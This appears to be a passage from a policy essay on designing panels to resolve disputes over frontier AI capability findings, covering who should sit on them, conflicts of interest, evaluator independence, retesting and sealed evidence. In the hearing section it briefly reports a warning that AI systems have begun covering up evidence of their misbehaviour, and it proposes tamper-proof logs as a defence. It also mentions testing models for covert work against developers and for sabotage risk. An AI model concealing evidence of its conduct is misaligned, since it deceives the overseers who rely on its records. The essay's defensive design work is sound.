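The best evidence on chairs comes from *Winning or Losing in Investor-to-State Dispute Resolution* (Donaubauer, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp, 2017), which uses UNCTAD's records of 739 disputes. It scores each tribunal's chair by the number of earlier appointments by investors minus the number by states. Investors were more likely to win under chairs with higher scores. The effect was weaker when the state's own nominee had more experience, so an experienced colleague may be able to restrain a biased chair.

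The score is crude because it counts only the difference between appointments by investors and by states. A president with 30 appointments by investors and 22 by states scores 8, the same as one with eight by investors and none by states, whose record is far more one-sided. The result is also a correlation, and the kinds of cases these presidents heard may explain part of it. Still, it is consistent with the arithmetic for a chair between two opposed nominees.

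Donaubauer and colleagues recommend choosing presidents who have not mostly served one side, which can conflict with wanting experienced ones. About a third of the presidents in their data had never sat as a party's nominee, but they had presided over an average of only 1.7 cases each. The 47 who had sat for both investors and states averaged 7.1 and handled 54% of all cases.

The chair's experience seems to matter more than that of the other panel members. Busch and Pelc studied panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rule on trade disputes between governments. Pauwelyn reports that they found the WTO's Appellate Body was far more likely to overturn rulings by inexperienced panels, and that this effect came entirely from the chair's experience, with no detectable effect from that of the other two members.

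Busch and Pelc's result is encouraging for AI panels, because most technical experts will never have judged a case. A panel could pair them with a chair who has run many hearings, perhaps in another field. But the Appellate Body reviewed only questions of law, so the result is no evidence that an experienced chair would help a panel decide factual questions, such as whether a model can design a dangerous virus.

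### Judges who are not lawyers

Non-lawyers have also long decided legal disputes on WTO panels. Pauwelyn reports that between 1995 and 2014, 44% of appointments went to people without a law degree, and 88% to people with a substantial government background, often as trade diplomats. At ICSID, 99.6% of arbitrators had a law degree.

The WTO's permanent staff make up for what the panellists don't know. Each panel gets at least one legal officer and one specialist in the trade agreement in dispute. They write issue papers before the hearing, explain technical and economic studies, suggest legal solutions and draft the report. ICSID's staff mostly do administrative work, and when they have pressed their own views, arbitrators have objected.

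Pauwelyn argues that the WTO's less expert panels enjoyed wider support than ICSID's star arbitrators, thanks partly to this staff and to the Appellate Body. Rogers, in *Apparent Dichotomies, Covert Similarities* (2016), thinks the basis for this conclusion should be reexamined. The Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, so one of the factors Pauwelyn cites no longer applies.

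The record on quality is mixed. Governments appealed 68% of panel reports, and the Appellate Body changed or reversed 84% of those it reviewed, though it fully reversed only 3%. These figures don't show whether diplomats made more legal errors, because there are no comparable figures for panels made up entirely of lawyers. The parties seemed to want more legal training on panels. The share of appointees with a law degree rose from 47% in the WTO's first five years to 69% in the five years to 2014, even though the formal requirements did not change.

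Pauwelyn also warns that strong staff and weak panellists can reinforce each other. Panellists with little time or expertise leave more of the work to the staff. The staff also propose panellists, and may avoid people who have ignored their advice. A panel for AI disputes could prevent this by giving its technical advisers no role in choosing panellists.

### Scientists, lawyers or both

A panel of scientists would be best at judging whether an evaluator's elicitation was fair. It would be worse at deciding what "in conjunction with" required in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, or whether a party had received a fair chance to answer. Scientists may also rely on knowledge that neither side presented, such as a similar experiment that a member remembers. The member might be right about it, but the developer or evaluator should be able to respond before it affects the ruling.

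*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) found that, across nine high-risk industries, public bodies that examined complex products themselves had a larger share of technical staff than those that oversaw private auditors. Technical specialists made up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. By analogy, a panel deciding what a model can do needs more scientists than one deciding whether an auditor followed the agreed procedure.

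The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing boards combine lawyers and scientists. Under the Atomic Energy Act, each board must have one member qualified to conduct hearings and two whom the Commission chooses for technical or other qualifications that suit the case. In 2010 a board refused to let the Department of Energy withdraw its application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. That refusal is evidence that such a board can rule against the government that pays its members. But the board was deciding a question of law, so the case doesn't show how well the technical members judge engineering.

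The weakness of this arrangement is that the lawyer has the deciding vote when the two scientists disagree, which will tend to happen on the hardest technical questions. If the scientists are each right 80% of the time and the lawyer 60%, and they judge independently, the board is right 83.2% of the time. Three scientists would be right 89.6% of the time. If the lawyer is right only half the time, the board is no more accurate than one scientist.

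Lawyers could instead decide everything, with scientists as advisers who have no vote. This needs fewer scientists, and the parties can see the advice and reply to it. But if all three lawyers follow one adviser, the panel is only as reliable as that adviser. If two advisers disagree, the lawyers may side with the more persuasive one. An adviser with that much influence should meet the same standards of independence as a voting member.

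A better panel would have a legally trained chair and three technical members, with only the technical members voting on what the model can do. On purely factual questions, it would be as accurate as a panel of three scientists. All four members could vote on what a safety framework means, with the chair breaking ties. The chair would run the hearing, make sure both sides could answer the evidence, and draft the list of questions at the start so that everyone knew which were technical.

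Some questions would be hard to classify. For example, whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems depends partly on the meaning of "many" and partly on how representative those two targets are. The chair could split the question, asking the technical members what success on those targets implies about other systems, and the whole panel what the threshold meant by "many". A dispute purely about wording needs fewer scientists, so the registrar could seat three lawyers and one technical member.

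Under the same assumptions, a panel with a chair and four technical members, all voting, would answer about 91% of technical questions correctly. That is a small gain for adding another scarce expert. A larger panel would make sense for the few disputes in which a mistake could be catastrophic, as long as the extra members came from different backgrounds.

### How many people could serve

The supply of experts may limit these choices more than the arithmetic does, because evaluators would be hiring the same people a panel needs. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, and that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU might need hundreds of auditing staff.

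The pool of technical panelists for disputes about biological weapons could be small. As a rough guess, ten organizations, including developers, public institutes and private evaluators, might each have a team of 12 working on this threat. Nearly all of those 120 people would be employed by a possible party to a dispute. Former staff could serve if they had left long enough ago to be independent but recently enough to know current methods. If there were one such person for every ten current staff, the roster would have 12 people. With five biological disputes a year and three technical members on each panel, each person would serve 1.25 times a year on average and reach ICSID's average of 4.2 appointments per arbitrator in under four years. Even random selection would then produce a closed circle like the one Puig found.

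The pool of experts in offensive cyber work is probably larger. Many security companies employ people who break into clients' systems with permission, and they can judge whether an attack on a browser is real even if they have never tested an AI model. Far fewer people can find unknown flaws in hardened systems, the skill that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold describes.

More people would qualify for panels on biological disputes if no member had to have every kind of expertise needed. A panel could have one member who understands model testing, one who has worked with dangerous pathogens and one who specialises in experimental design. Members with different backgrounds would also be less likely to make the same mistakes. But the other two might defer to the pathogen expert on questions about pathogens, so that the expert would in effect decide those questions alone. A non-voting adviser with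 the same specialism could check that expert's reasoning.

Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly. A panel could do the same. But contracts alone would not ensure that experts have the right security clearances, which Stein and colleagues think should be required for tests with deep access to the most capable models.

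Public laboratories such as Los Alamos in the United States and Porton Down in Britain already employ scientists who work on dangerous pathogens and hold clearances, and many of them have never worked for an AI company. WTO member governments agree, as a general rule, to let their officials serve on the organization's dispute panels. A government could similarly require its laboratories to release scientists for AI panels. Some of these laboratories work with developers, as Los Alamos has with OpenAI, so the registrar would still have to check each candidate's ties.

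A scientist from a government laboratory is a poor choice when that government is a party. If OpenAI disputed a finding by AISI, a panellist from Porton Down would work for the same government as the evaluator. The WTO avoids this problem by barring citizens of the countries in a dispute unless the parties agree otherwise. Partly as a result, nearly a quarter of its panel appointments from 1995 to 2014 went to people from New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland.

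An AI panel could also recruit members from countries that have no frontier developer and no stake in the case, but governments will seldom show foreigners their most sensitive work on biological weapons. When a dispute involves such work, scientists from the government's own laboratories could advise on it without voting. The voting members would come from elsewhere, including allied countries whose clearances the government accepts.

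## Disclosing and removing conflicts of interest

A fair draw can still pick a panelist who owns shares in the developer or used to work for the evaluator. The registrar needs to know about such ties before the draw, and somebody has to decide which ones disqualify a person.

### What a candidate declares

In 2023, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted its *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute Resolution* (2024). The code requires candidates to disclose anything likely to raise "justifiable doubts" about their independence or impartiality, however long ago it happened. A doubt is justifiable if a reasonable person who knew the facts would think the arbitrator likely to be influenced by something other than the merits of the case.

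Candidates must also disclose every item on a fixed list, whether or not they see a problem. The list covers financial, business, professional and close personal relationships over the past five years with the parties, their lawyers, the other arbitrators, the expert witnesses and anyone with an interest in the outcome, such as a funder. It also covers earlier cases and appointments. The list is the more useful half of the rule, because a candidate who believes a grant never influenced them would probably leave it out if given the choice. The duty to disclose continues throughout the case, and anyone in doubt must disclose.

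The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) sort arbitrators' ties into red, orange and green lists. The red list covers serious ties, some of which the parties can expressly accept and others of which they cannot waive, such as a directorship with one side. Arbitrators must disclose ties on the orange list, such as having acted for a party in the past three years, and a party that does not object within 30 days loses the right to do so. Ties on the green list, such as a small holding in a publicly listed company, need no disclosure.

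An AI panel could use the same grading with different entries. The table proposes some. Its time limits are judgement calls.

| Tie | What the candidate declares | What rules the candidate out |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and options | All holdings in frontier developers, and any bet on a model's release or abilities | A direct holding in any frontier developer |
| Jobs | Employers and clients of the past five years, and any current applications or offers | Work for a party in the past two years, or job talks with one |
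| Grants and computing credits | All support over five years, with credits valued at list price | Current support from a party |
| Model access | Non-public access over five years, and its conditions | Current work that depends on a party's permission |
| Published views | Articles, posts, petitions and testimony on AI risk | A public opinion on the disputed finding |
| Personal ties | Partners, relatives, housemates, close friends and office-mates who work for a party | A partner, close relative or housemate at a party, or a close friend who worked on the disputed finding |

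A "party" here means the developer, the evaluator, the regulator or any watchdog group that brought the claim. Two years of working at AISI therefore count toward a panelist's conflicts of interest the same as two years at OpenAI.

### Who sees the declaration and who checks it

Investment arbitrators disclose potential conflicts to the parties, their fellow arbitrators and the institution running the case by the time they are appointed. An AI panel may have only days, so members should declare all their interests when they join the roster and update their declarations whenever something changes. Once the registrar has drawn names for a case, both sides would receive the relevant parts of those members' declarations.

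UNCITRAL relies mainly on candidates to search their own records, but a registrar for AI disputes could do better because a few organisations hold the matching records. Once a year, it could send the roster to every developer and evaluator and ask which members they had employed, paid, or given credits or special access. It would then ask members about any mismatch with their declarations. The registrar could also have an accounting firm check one-fifth of the members at random each year. Over five years, a member would have a 67% chance of being checked at least once.

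Confidentiality agreements can prevent candidates from disclosing whom they have worked for. Under the UNCITRAL code, a candidate who cannot name a client may describe the industry and region instead, but must decline the appointment if the hidden tie would raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality. The parties to an AI dispute would learn almost nothing from "a technology company in California". Developers who accept the panel's authority should therefore release people from any duty to hide that they worked for the developer, though the content of the work could stay secret.

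Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A similar register would suit panel members' jobs, grants and holdings. Publishing members' friendships and relationships, however, would expose people who never applied to join the roster. Members could declare these to the registrar alone, who would tell the parties only what they needed in order to object.

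### Shares, options and index funds

Many experts in frontier AI own equity in a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold it if they disclose it. Any voting member of a panel may cast the deciding vote, so the rule for lead auditors should apply to all of them.

The ban should also cover shares in rival developers. A ruling that delays one company's model helps its competitors, so a member with shares in Google could profit from a finding against OpenAI.

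Index funds create a smaller conflict of interest than direct shareholdings. Suppose a member has $200,000 in a fund that invests 3% of its money in one developer. The member's indirect stake is $6,000, and if a ruling moved the developer's share price by 10%, the member would gain or lose $600. A former employee with $2 million in the developer's shares would gain or lose $200,000. Banning broad funds would exclude almost anyone with a pension and would remove very little temptation. A fund that invests only in AI companies is closer to a direct holding, and members should have to sell it.

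Former staff of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring people with recent ties to a developer as subcontractors for a narrow technical task. They admit that a lead auditor could then act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. A panel would be safer calling such people as witnesses, whom both sides could question in the open.

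### Past jobs, future jobs and double roles

Many investment arbitrators also work as lawyers or expert witnesses in other investment cases, a practice known as double-hatting. They may be tempted to read a treaty clause broadly in one case so that they can cite the ruling for a client in another. *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration* (Langford, Behn and Lie, 2017) found that nearly half of the cases it studied had at least one arbitrator who was acting as a lawyer in another investment case at the same time. This figure does not measure how often arbitrators gave in to the temptation.

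Kiseleva (2026), in *Double-hatting in the Investor-State Dispute Settlement system*, points out that arbitrators with double roles give tribunals access to highly specialised expertise, and thinks the case for a permanent court that would restrict such roles is debatable. Some arbitrators now give up their other roles voluntarily.

UNCITRAL chose a partial ban. While serving, an arbitrator may not act as a lawyer or expert witness in another proceeding that involves the same government measure, the same or a related party, or the same provision of the same treaty. After the arbitrator stops serving, the ban continues for three years for the same measure or party and one year for the same provision. "Same" means identical, so an arbitrator deciding a claim about expropriation under the Energy Charter Treaty may still argue a case about fair treatment under another article of that treaty.

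In a capability dispute, the disputed model would replace the measure, and the wording of a capability threshold would replace the treaty provision. But a rule that covered only "identical" wording would leave a gap. A member could decide that two systems count as "many" while advising another developer whose framework says "numerous". The ruling would help that client even though the two texts differ. The AI rule should therefore cover any work on a similar threshold.

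The UNCITRAL limits cover only legal representation and expert testimony. They do not specifically stop an arbitrator from taking a salaried job with the winning side a month after the award, although the code does forbid arbitrators to let prospective relationships influence them. AI researchers are more likely to become a party's employees than its advocates, so a panel needs a rule that bars its members from accepting a job, consulting contract or grant from either side for two years after a ruling.

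The wait before joining a panel is harder to set, because there are few experts and their knowledge goes out of date. Suppose people leave a developer at a steady rate and stay familiar with current testing methods for three years. A two-year wait would leave one-third of the former employees with current knowledge eligible, and a one-year wait would leave two-thirds. The two-year rule in the table applies only to disputes involving the former employer. Someone who left OpenAI eight months ago and holds no OpenAI shares could hear a dispute between Google and AISI after declaring the old job. No wait would be long enough for someone who helped build the test or model in dispute.

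Parties to an investment dispute can jointly waive the limits on double roles. In an AI dispute, both sides might accept a panel member whom the public would have reason to distrust, so a waiver should also require the registrar's consent.

### Grants, computing credits and access

Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits suit AI, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that works only for such companies and earns the same from each would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and more than ten to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and note that auditors could also reduce their dependence by taking other kinds of work.

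Another weakness of the benchmark is that it counts only fees. Some evaluators refuse cash from developers but accept computing credits or tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, takes no money from frontier AI companies or their executives but accepts credits from six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A laboratory with $2 million in cash from other sources and $500,000 in credits from one developer would get 20% of its resources from that developer, but a test based on fees would put the share at zero. Valuing credits at list price fixes this, though it overstates their worth to a laboratory that would never have bought so many.

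Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard for evaluators, bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They think the ban on payment by results is too weak by itself, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report.

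METR's assessment of AI progress at Anthropic shows why the declaration should list access separately. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks with the company and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

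Anthropic had more control over the text of an earlier evaluation, which covered its model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) says in a note on independence that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

### The argument over METR's independence

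In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges argued in response that METR was too close to Anthropic for the comparison to hold (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026).

Gyges quotes METR's own statement that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and that an organisation that accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not independent. According to the post, METR grew out of an organisation funded by the charity Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invest in Anthropic, and it recently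 received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

Gyges's comparison with banking is persuasive on one point. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator whose main project takes place inside a developer will find the operational condition hard to meet.

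The best evidence that METR is impartial is its published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which a friendly reviewer would have found awkward to write. The evidence is inconclusive because nobody knows what an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would have written.

Panel members have to be as independent as judges, but METR does not, because it is an evaluator and others can criticise its work. Under the proposed rules, current METR staff could not hear a case involving Anthropic, whichever side they seemed likely to favour. They might also be unable to hear one about OpenAI, because METR worked inside that company for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Former staff could serve after two years.

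Charnock and colleagues recommend settling in advance an evaluator's independence, its access rights and the developer's limited right to redact. Such terms would make future evaluators less vulnerable to a developer's displeasure. They also propose vetting and cooling-off periods, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. A panel would need the same safeguards to protect its rulings as well.

### Donors, opinions and friendships

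Ties to evaluators and campaign groups deserve the same suspicion as ties to developers. A campaigner with no shares at stake may still belong to an organisation that raises money by warning about the kind of model under dispute. UNCITRAL's rule on third-party funders is useful here because a donor that pays most of an evaluator's budget has an interest in how the evaluator's work fares, so candidates should declare grants from that donor too.

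Excluding everyone with a grant from a donor that also funds one of the parties would be excessive, since a few charities pay for much of the research on AI safety. A sensible limit would exclude only people whose current salary depends on a donor that also supplies a large part of a party's budget. It is often unclear which party a grant might lead someone to favour. If Coefficient Giving's donors have invested in a developer, as Gyges claims, a researcher with one of its grants could be suspected of favouring either that developer or the evaluators Coefficient Giving supports.

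Panelists' opinions need a lighter rule than their financial interests, because anyone who knows enough to judge an elicitation dispute has probably written about elicitation. UNCITRAL defines impartiality to include having no predisposition on the issues, and in its commentary it asks candidates to mention publications that could raise justifiable doubts. The bar association's guidelines put a general legal opinion on the green list, but require disclosure if the arbitrator has publicly taken a position on the case itself.

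A panel could draw the same line, excluding anyone who has taken a public position on the case. A candidate who has written that most capability tests are too weak could serve, as could one who has called fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks exaggerated. Nathan Calvin of Encode could not have judged the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex after saying that the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him. An independent researcher who had publicly defended OpenAI's reading would also have been excluded. Someone who has signed a petition to ban advanced AI is a harder case. If the petition says that no frontier model can be safe, the signer has already answered the question that many disputes will raise, as has anyone who has declared that no current model could be dangerous.

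UNCITRAL counts a long-term friendship as a close personal relationship, but not a casual acquaintance or having been in the same class at school. This test is workable even in a field where people meet at the same conferences. Shared offices fall between friendship and casual acquaintance, so candidates should declare them and say whether they regularly talked about work with people from either side.

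### What disclosure does to advice

Most of these rules assume that people can allow for a conflict once they know about it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had studied the jar closely sent each volunteer a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

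Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, and the average guess was roughly $14. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about the incentive and about $24 when the guesser did, and the average guesses were roughly $17 and $18. Guessers who had been warned did discount the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have felt that it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned, or they may have exaggerated because they expected the guesser to discount their advice.

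Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure works better. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it, and the advice improved. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, since refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

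The participants in these studies were giving and taking advice, often for small sums, so the lessons for adjudicators are inferences. The studies suggest publishing the rules well before anyone joins the roster, so that experts have time to sell shares or turn down consulting jobs. They also suggest that the registrar, rather than the candidate, should tell the parties about a tie and take their objections in confidence, because a small evaluator may not want to accuse a prominent scientist to their face.

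The guessers could take a few dollars off a suspicious suggestion, but even with perfect disclosure, nobody can adjust a panel member's vote for bias in the same way. A member must therefore be excluded if they could gain from the result, depend on one side, have a partner or housemate there, or have already announced an answer. Disclosure is enough for older jobs, broad index funds, general opinions and ordinary professional acquaintance.

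### Who rules on a challenge

A challenge is a party's formal request to remove an adjudicator. UNCITRAL's code leaves challenges to whatever arbitration rules apply. At ICSID, a party must file a challenge within 21 days after the tribunal forms or after the party learns of the problem, and the case normally stops until the challenge is decided. The other two arbitrators decide it, but if they disagree, or if the challenge is to a majority of the tribunal, the chairman of ICSID's governing council decides. Under the ICSID Convention, the challenge must show a "manifest" lack of the qualities required of an arbitrator.

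ICSID's decision-makers have upheld only a handful of challenges, well under one in ten of those they have ruled on. One exception was *Blue Bank v. Venezuela* (2013), in which the chairman removed an arbitrator whose law firm was acting against Venezuela in a parallel case. The rate may be low partly because parties file weak challenges to cause delay and some arbitrators with real conflicts resign before a ruling. But the word "manifest" also makes the standard hard to meet, and colleagues who may sit with the challenged arbitrator again have a reason to be lenient.

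A panel for AI disputes should refer each challenge to someone who will never sit with the challenged member, such as a retired judge on a fixed term. That person should apply UNCITRAL's reasonable-person test and not require bias to be manifest. Doubts need not be resolved in the member's favour, because removing a member before the hearing does little harm if a replacement is ready.

The registrar can have replacements ready by drawing more names than the panel needs. If each person drawn has an independent 20% chance of being ruled out, drawing three names will fill a three-person panel only 51% of the time. With five names, at least three people will remain 94% of the time. Each side could have two days to object, and the judge two more to decide. The spare members could then follow the hearing in case a conflict emerged later.

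These deadlines favour a developer that can afford to have five people investigated over a weekend. A small evaluator would have to rely on the declarations, which is another reason for the registrar to do the checking and give both sides the same file.

A party might also discover a conflict early but object only if the hearing goes badly. The bar association's guidelines discourage this by treating a party as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed. In an AI case, a party that waited would lose the right to object, but the judge should still be able to remove the member, because the public has not waived its objection.

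When a member fails to disclose a tie, the judge would have to decide whether the tie was disqualifying and whether the member omitted it deliberately. Under the UNCITRAL code, such a failure does not necessarily prove bias, so a member who forgot a small, harmless grant could stay. A member who knowingly hid that grant should leave both the panel and the roster, even if it would have been acceptable if declared.

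## Hearing the case: tests, secret evidence, burden of proof and deadlines

In the invented case, the evaluator starts proceedings by filing a claim that the developer's model can complete at least 50% of the cybersecurity tasks in the framework's class. The developer answers that the figure is closer to 30%. While the registrar draws and vets the panel, both sides can hand over the material supporting their figures.

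### What each side hands over

The evaluator should word its claim so that evidence could prove it wrong. For example, "The model succeeds on at least half of these tasks with these tools" can be tested, but "The model is a serious cyber risk" is too vague. Apollo Research is a group that tests whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising whole assessments this way, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

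There is no agreement on what evidence the two sides should exchange. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators working inside a developer should see or how they should report it. The nearest thing to a checklist is *STREAM*, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. It is meant to let outsiders judge from a published report whether a test of chemical or biological capabilities was rigorous. Under *STREAM*, developers should report which threat the test relates to, how testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to elicit the ability, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how the results led to the conclusion. Most of this should also work for cybersecurity tests.

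A panel also needs the files behind the report. In the invented case, each side would hand over the exact version of the model it tested, its prompts and software tools, the marking scheme, a record of the time and computing power it spent on elicitation, and transcripts of every attempt, including unscored ones. Without the unscored attempts, the panel couldn't tell whether a tester had run the tasks five times and reported only the run that suited it best. The evaluator would also hand over the tasks it used for extra training.

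Evaluators would have to reveal more than they usually publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had an appendix on methods, but Cotra acknowledges that it left out the prompts and the code. Readers can manage without those, but a developer facing an adverse ruling should be able to see them.

The panel also needs to know that the transcripts are genuine. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that the tools for observing these systems should count as critical to security. Transcripts should therefore come from logs that the model could not edit. On the day of filing, each side could also give the registrar a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.

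These files may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the developer's transcripts show that the model ran out of permitted steps on nine tasks, and that it would have finished eight of them with more time. The developer's score would then rise from 12 out of 40 to 20, or 50%. Suppose also that four of the evaluator's 40 tasks closely resemble the model's training examples, and that the model solved all four. Without them, the evaluator's score would fall from 22 out of 40 to 18 out of 36, also 50%. Both sides' complaints would be justified, and both corrected scores would be exactly at the threshold.

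### When to run the test again

A panel should order a new test when the files don't resolve a conflict that matters to the ruling, as is the case here. A set-up error like the one in AISI's December test would also be a good reason to retest, if it could have changed the result. The panel doesn't need a new test to settle a dispute over wording.

A laboratory with no part in the dispute should run the test. This could be another country's public institute or a private evaluator that neither side has recently paid. If the developer doesn't want the model to leave its premises, the laboratory can work on the developer's computers while both sides watch. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). The laboratory should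 therefore record the test in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

The chair would set the test method before anyone sees a result. In the invented case, the laboratory would use 160 new tasks from the same class, which neither side had seen, with one scored attempt at each. The developer and the evaluator could suggest elicitation methods and try them on separate practice tasks, with equal budgets. The laboratory would then use the method that worked best on those practice tasks. This would address the evaluator's complaint about weak elicitation and the developer's complaint about rehearsed answers. The framework does not cover elicitation, so the panel would first have to rule on how much elicitation the framework requires.

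Using four times as many tasks halves the margin of error, from about 15 percentage points to about 8. The panel should allow only one retest unless that retest goes wrong. A model with a true success rate of 55% would succeed on 80 or fewer of 160 tasks about 12% of the time. A developer that could demand three retests would have a 31% chance of getting at least one such score, and an evaluator could exploit repeated tests in the same way.

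New evidence may also come from elsewhere. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February conclusion partly because of what people had learned about the model since its release. The panel should admit such evidence until the hearing ends, as long as the other side has time to answer it.

### What developers can keep secret now

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also have reason to worry about how well others would protect their secrets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing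 sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A panel that held the secrets of several developers and evaluators would be a more attractive target.

Developers let evaluators publish on widely varying terms during 2026. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw partway through for any reason and redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

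Anthropic had the right to veto or redact any part of the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, but did neither. The reviewers had started under older terms and expected different ones in future.

Anthropic had announced the new terms five days earlier, when it gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication under these terms. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

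METR describes a broader right to redact for its November study, covering any non-public information. METR could still disclose the redactions, say whether its findings depended heavily on them, and freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of the four, Apollo Research, describing its terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,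 Sam Altman, promised in September.

These terms govern what the public sees. A panel needs a different rule for what its members see, because a party that can withhold evidence from them has too much control over the result.

### How a panel could hear secret evidence

Cleared members could see everything relevant. To limit who knows what, METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. A panel could likewise give each file only to the members who need it, including everyone voting on a question the file bears on.

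The other side must also be able to answer the evidence. Each side could name one lawyer and one technical expert, who would read the secret files and promise not to share them with the rest of their team. The developer's expert could not be someone who trains models, because the evaluator's test questions might then be used to train the next one. The evaluator's expert could not advise a rival developer. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer represents someone who may not see the evidence. After seeing it, the lawyer usually can't ask the client about it, even though the client may be the only person who could spot a mistake. A panel for AI disputes could reduce this problem by letting the experts send written questions to their own side, once the chair had checked that the questions revealed nothing secret.

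The panel could publish a decision with its answer, its reasons, and as much of the evidence as possible, and put the rest in a sealed annex. Both sides would probably try to put too much in the annex. In the copyright suit that a group of authors brought against Anthropic, the court complained of "an epidemic of oversealing" by both sides (*Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026)). The judge denied every pending request for secrecy, then gave the parties a second chance to narrow them. Under the rules the court applied, whoever wants a record sealed must justify it with more than vague claims of harm.

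An AI panel should adopt the same burden and apply it line by line. It could also ask a member of the roster who is not on the panel to review a sealed annex and give a view on what was withheld and why. This would give the public some assurance that the panel was not hiding its own mistakes. METR (2026) did a similar review in March of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the report, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and gave its view of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

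If a party still refuses to hand over evidence, the panel can draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the evidence would have hurt that party's case. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence allow arbitrators to do this when a party withholds a document without a satisfactory explanation.

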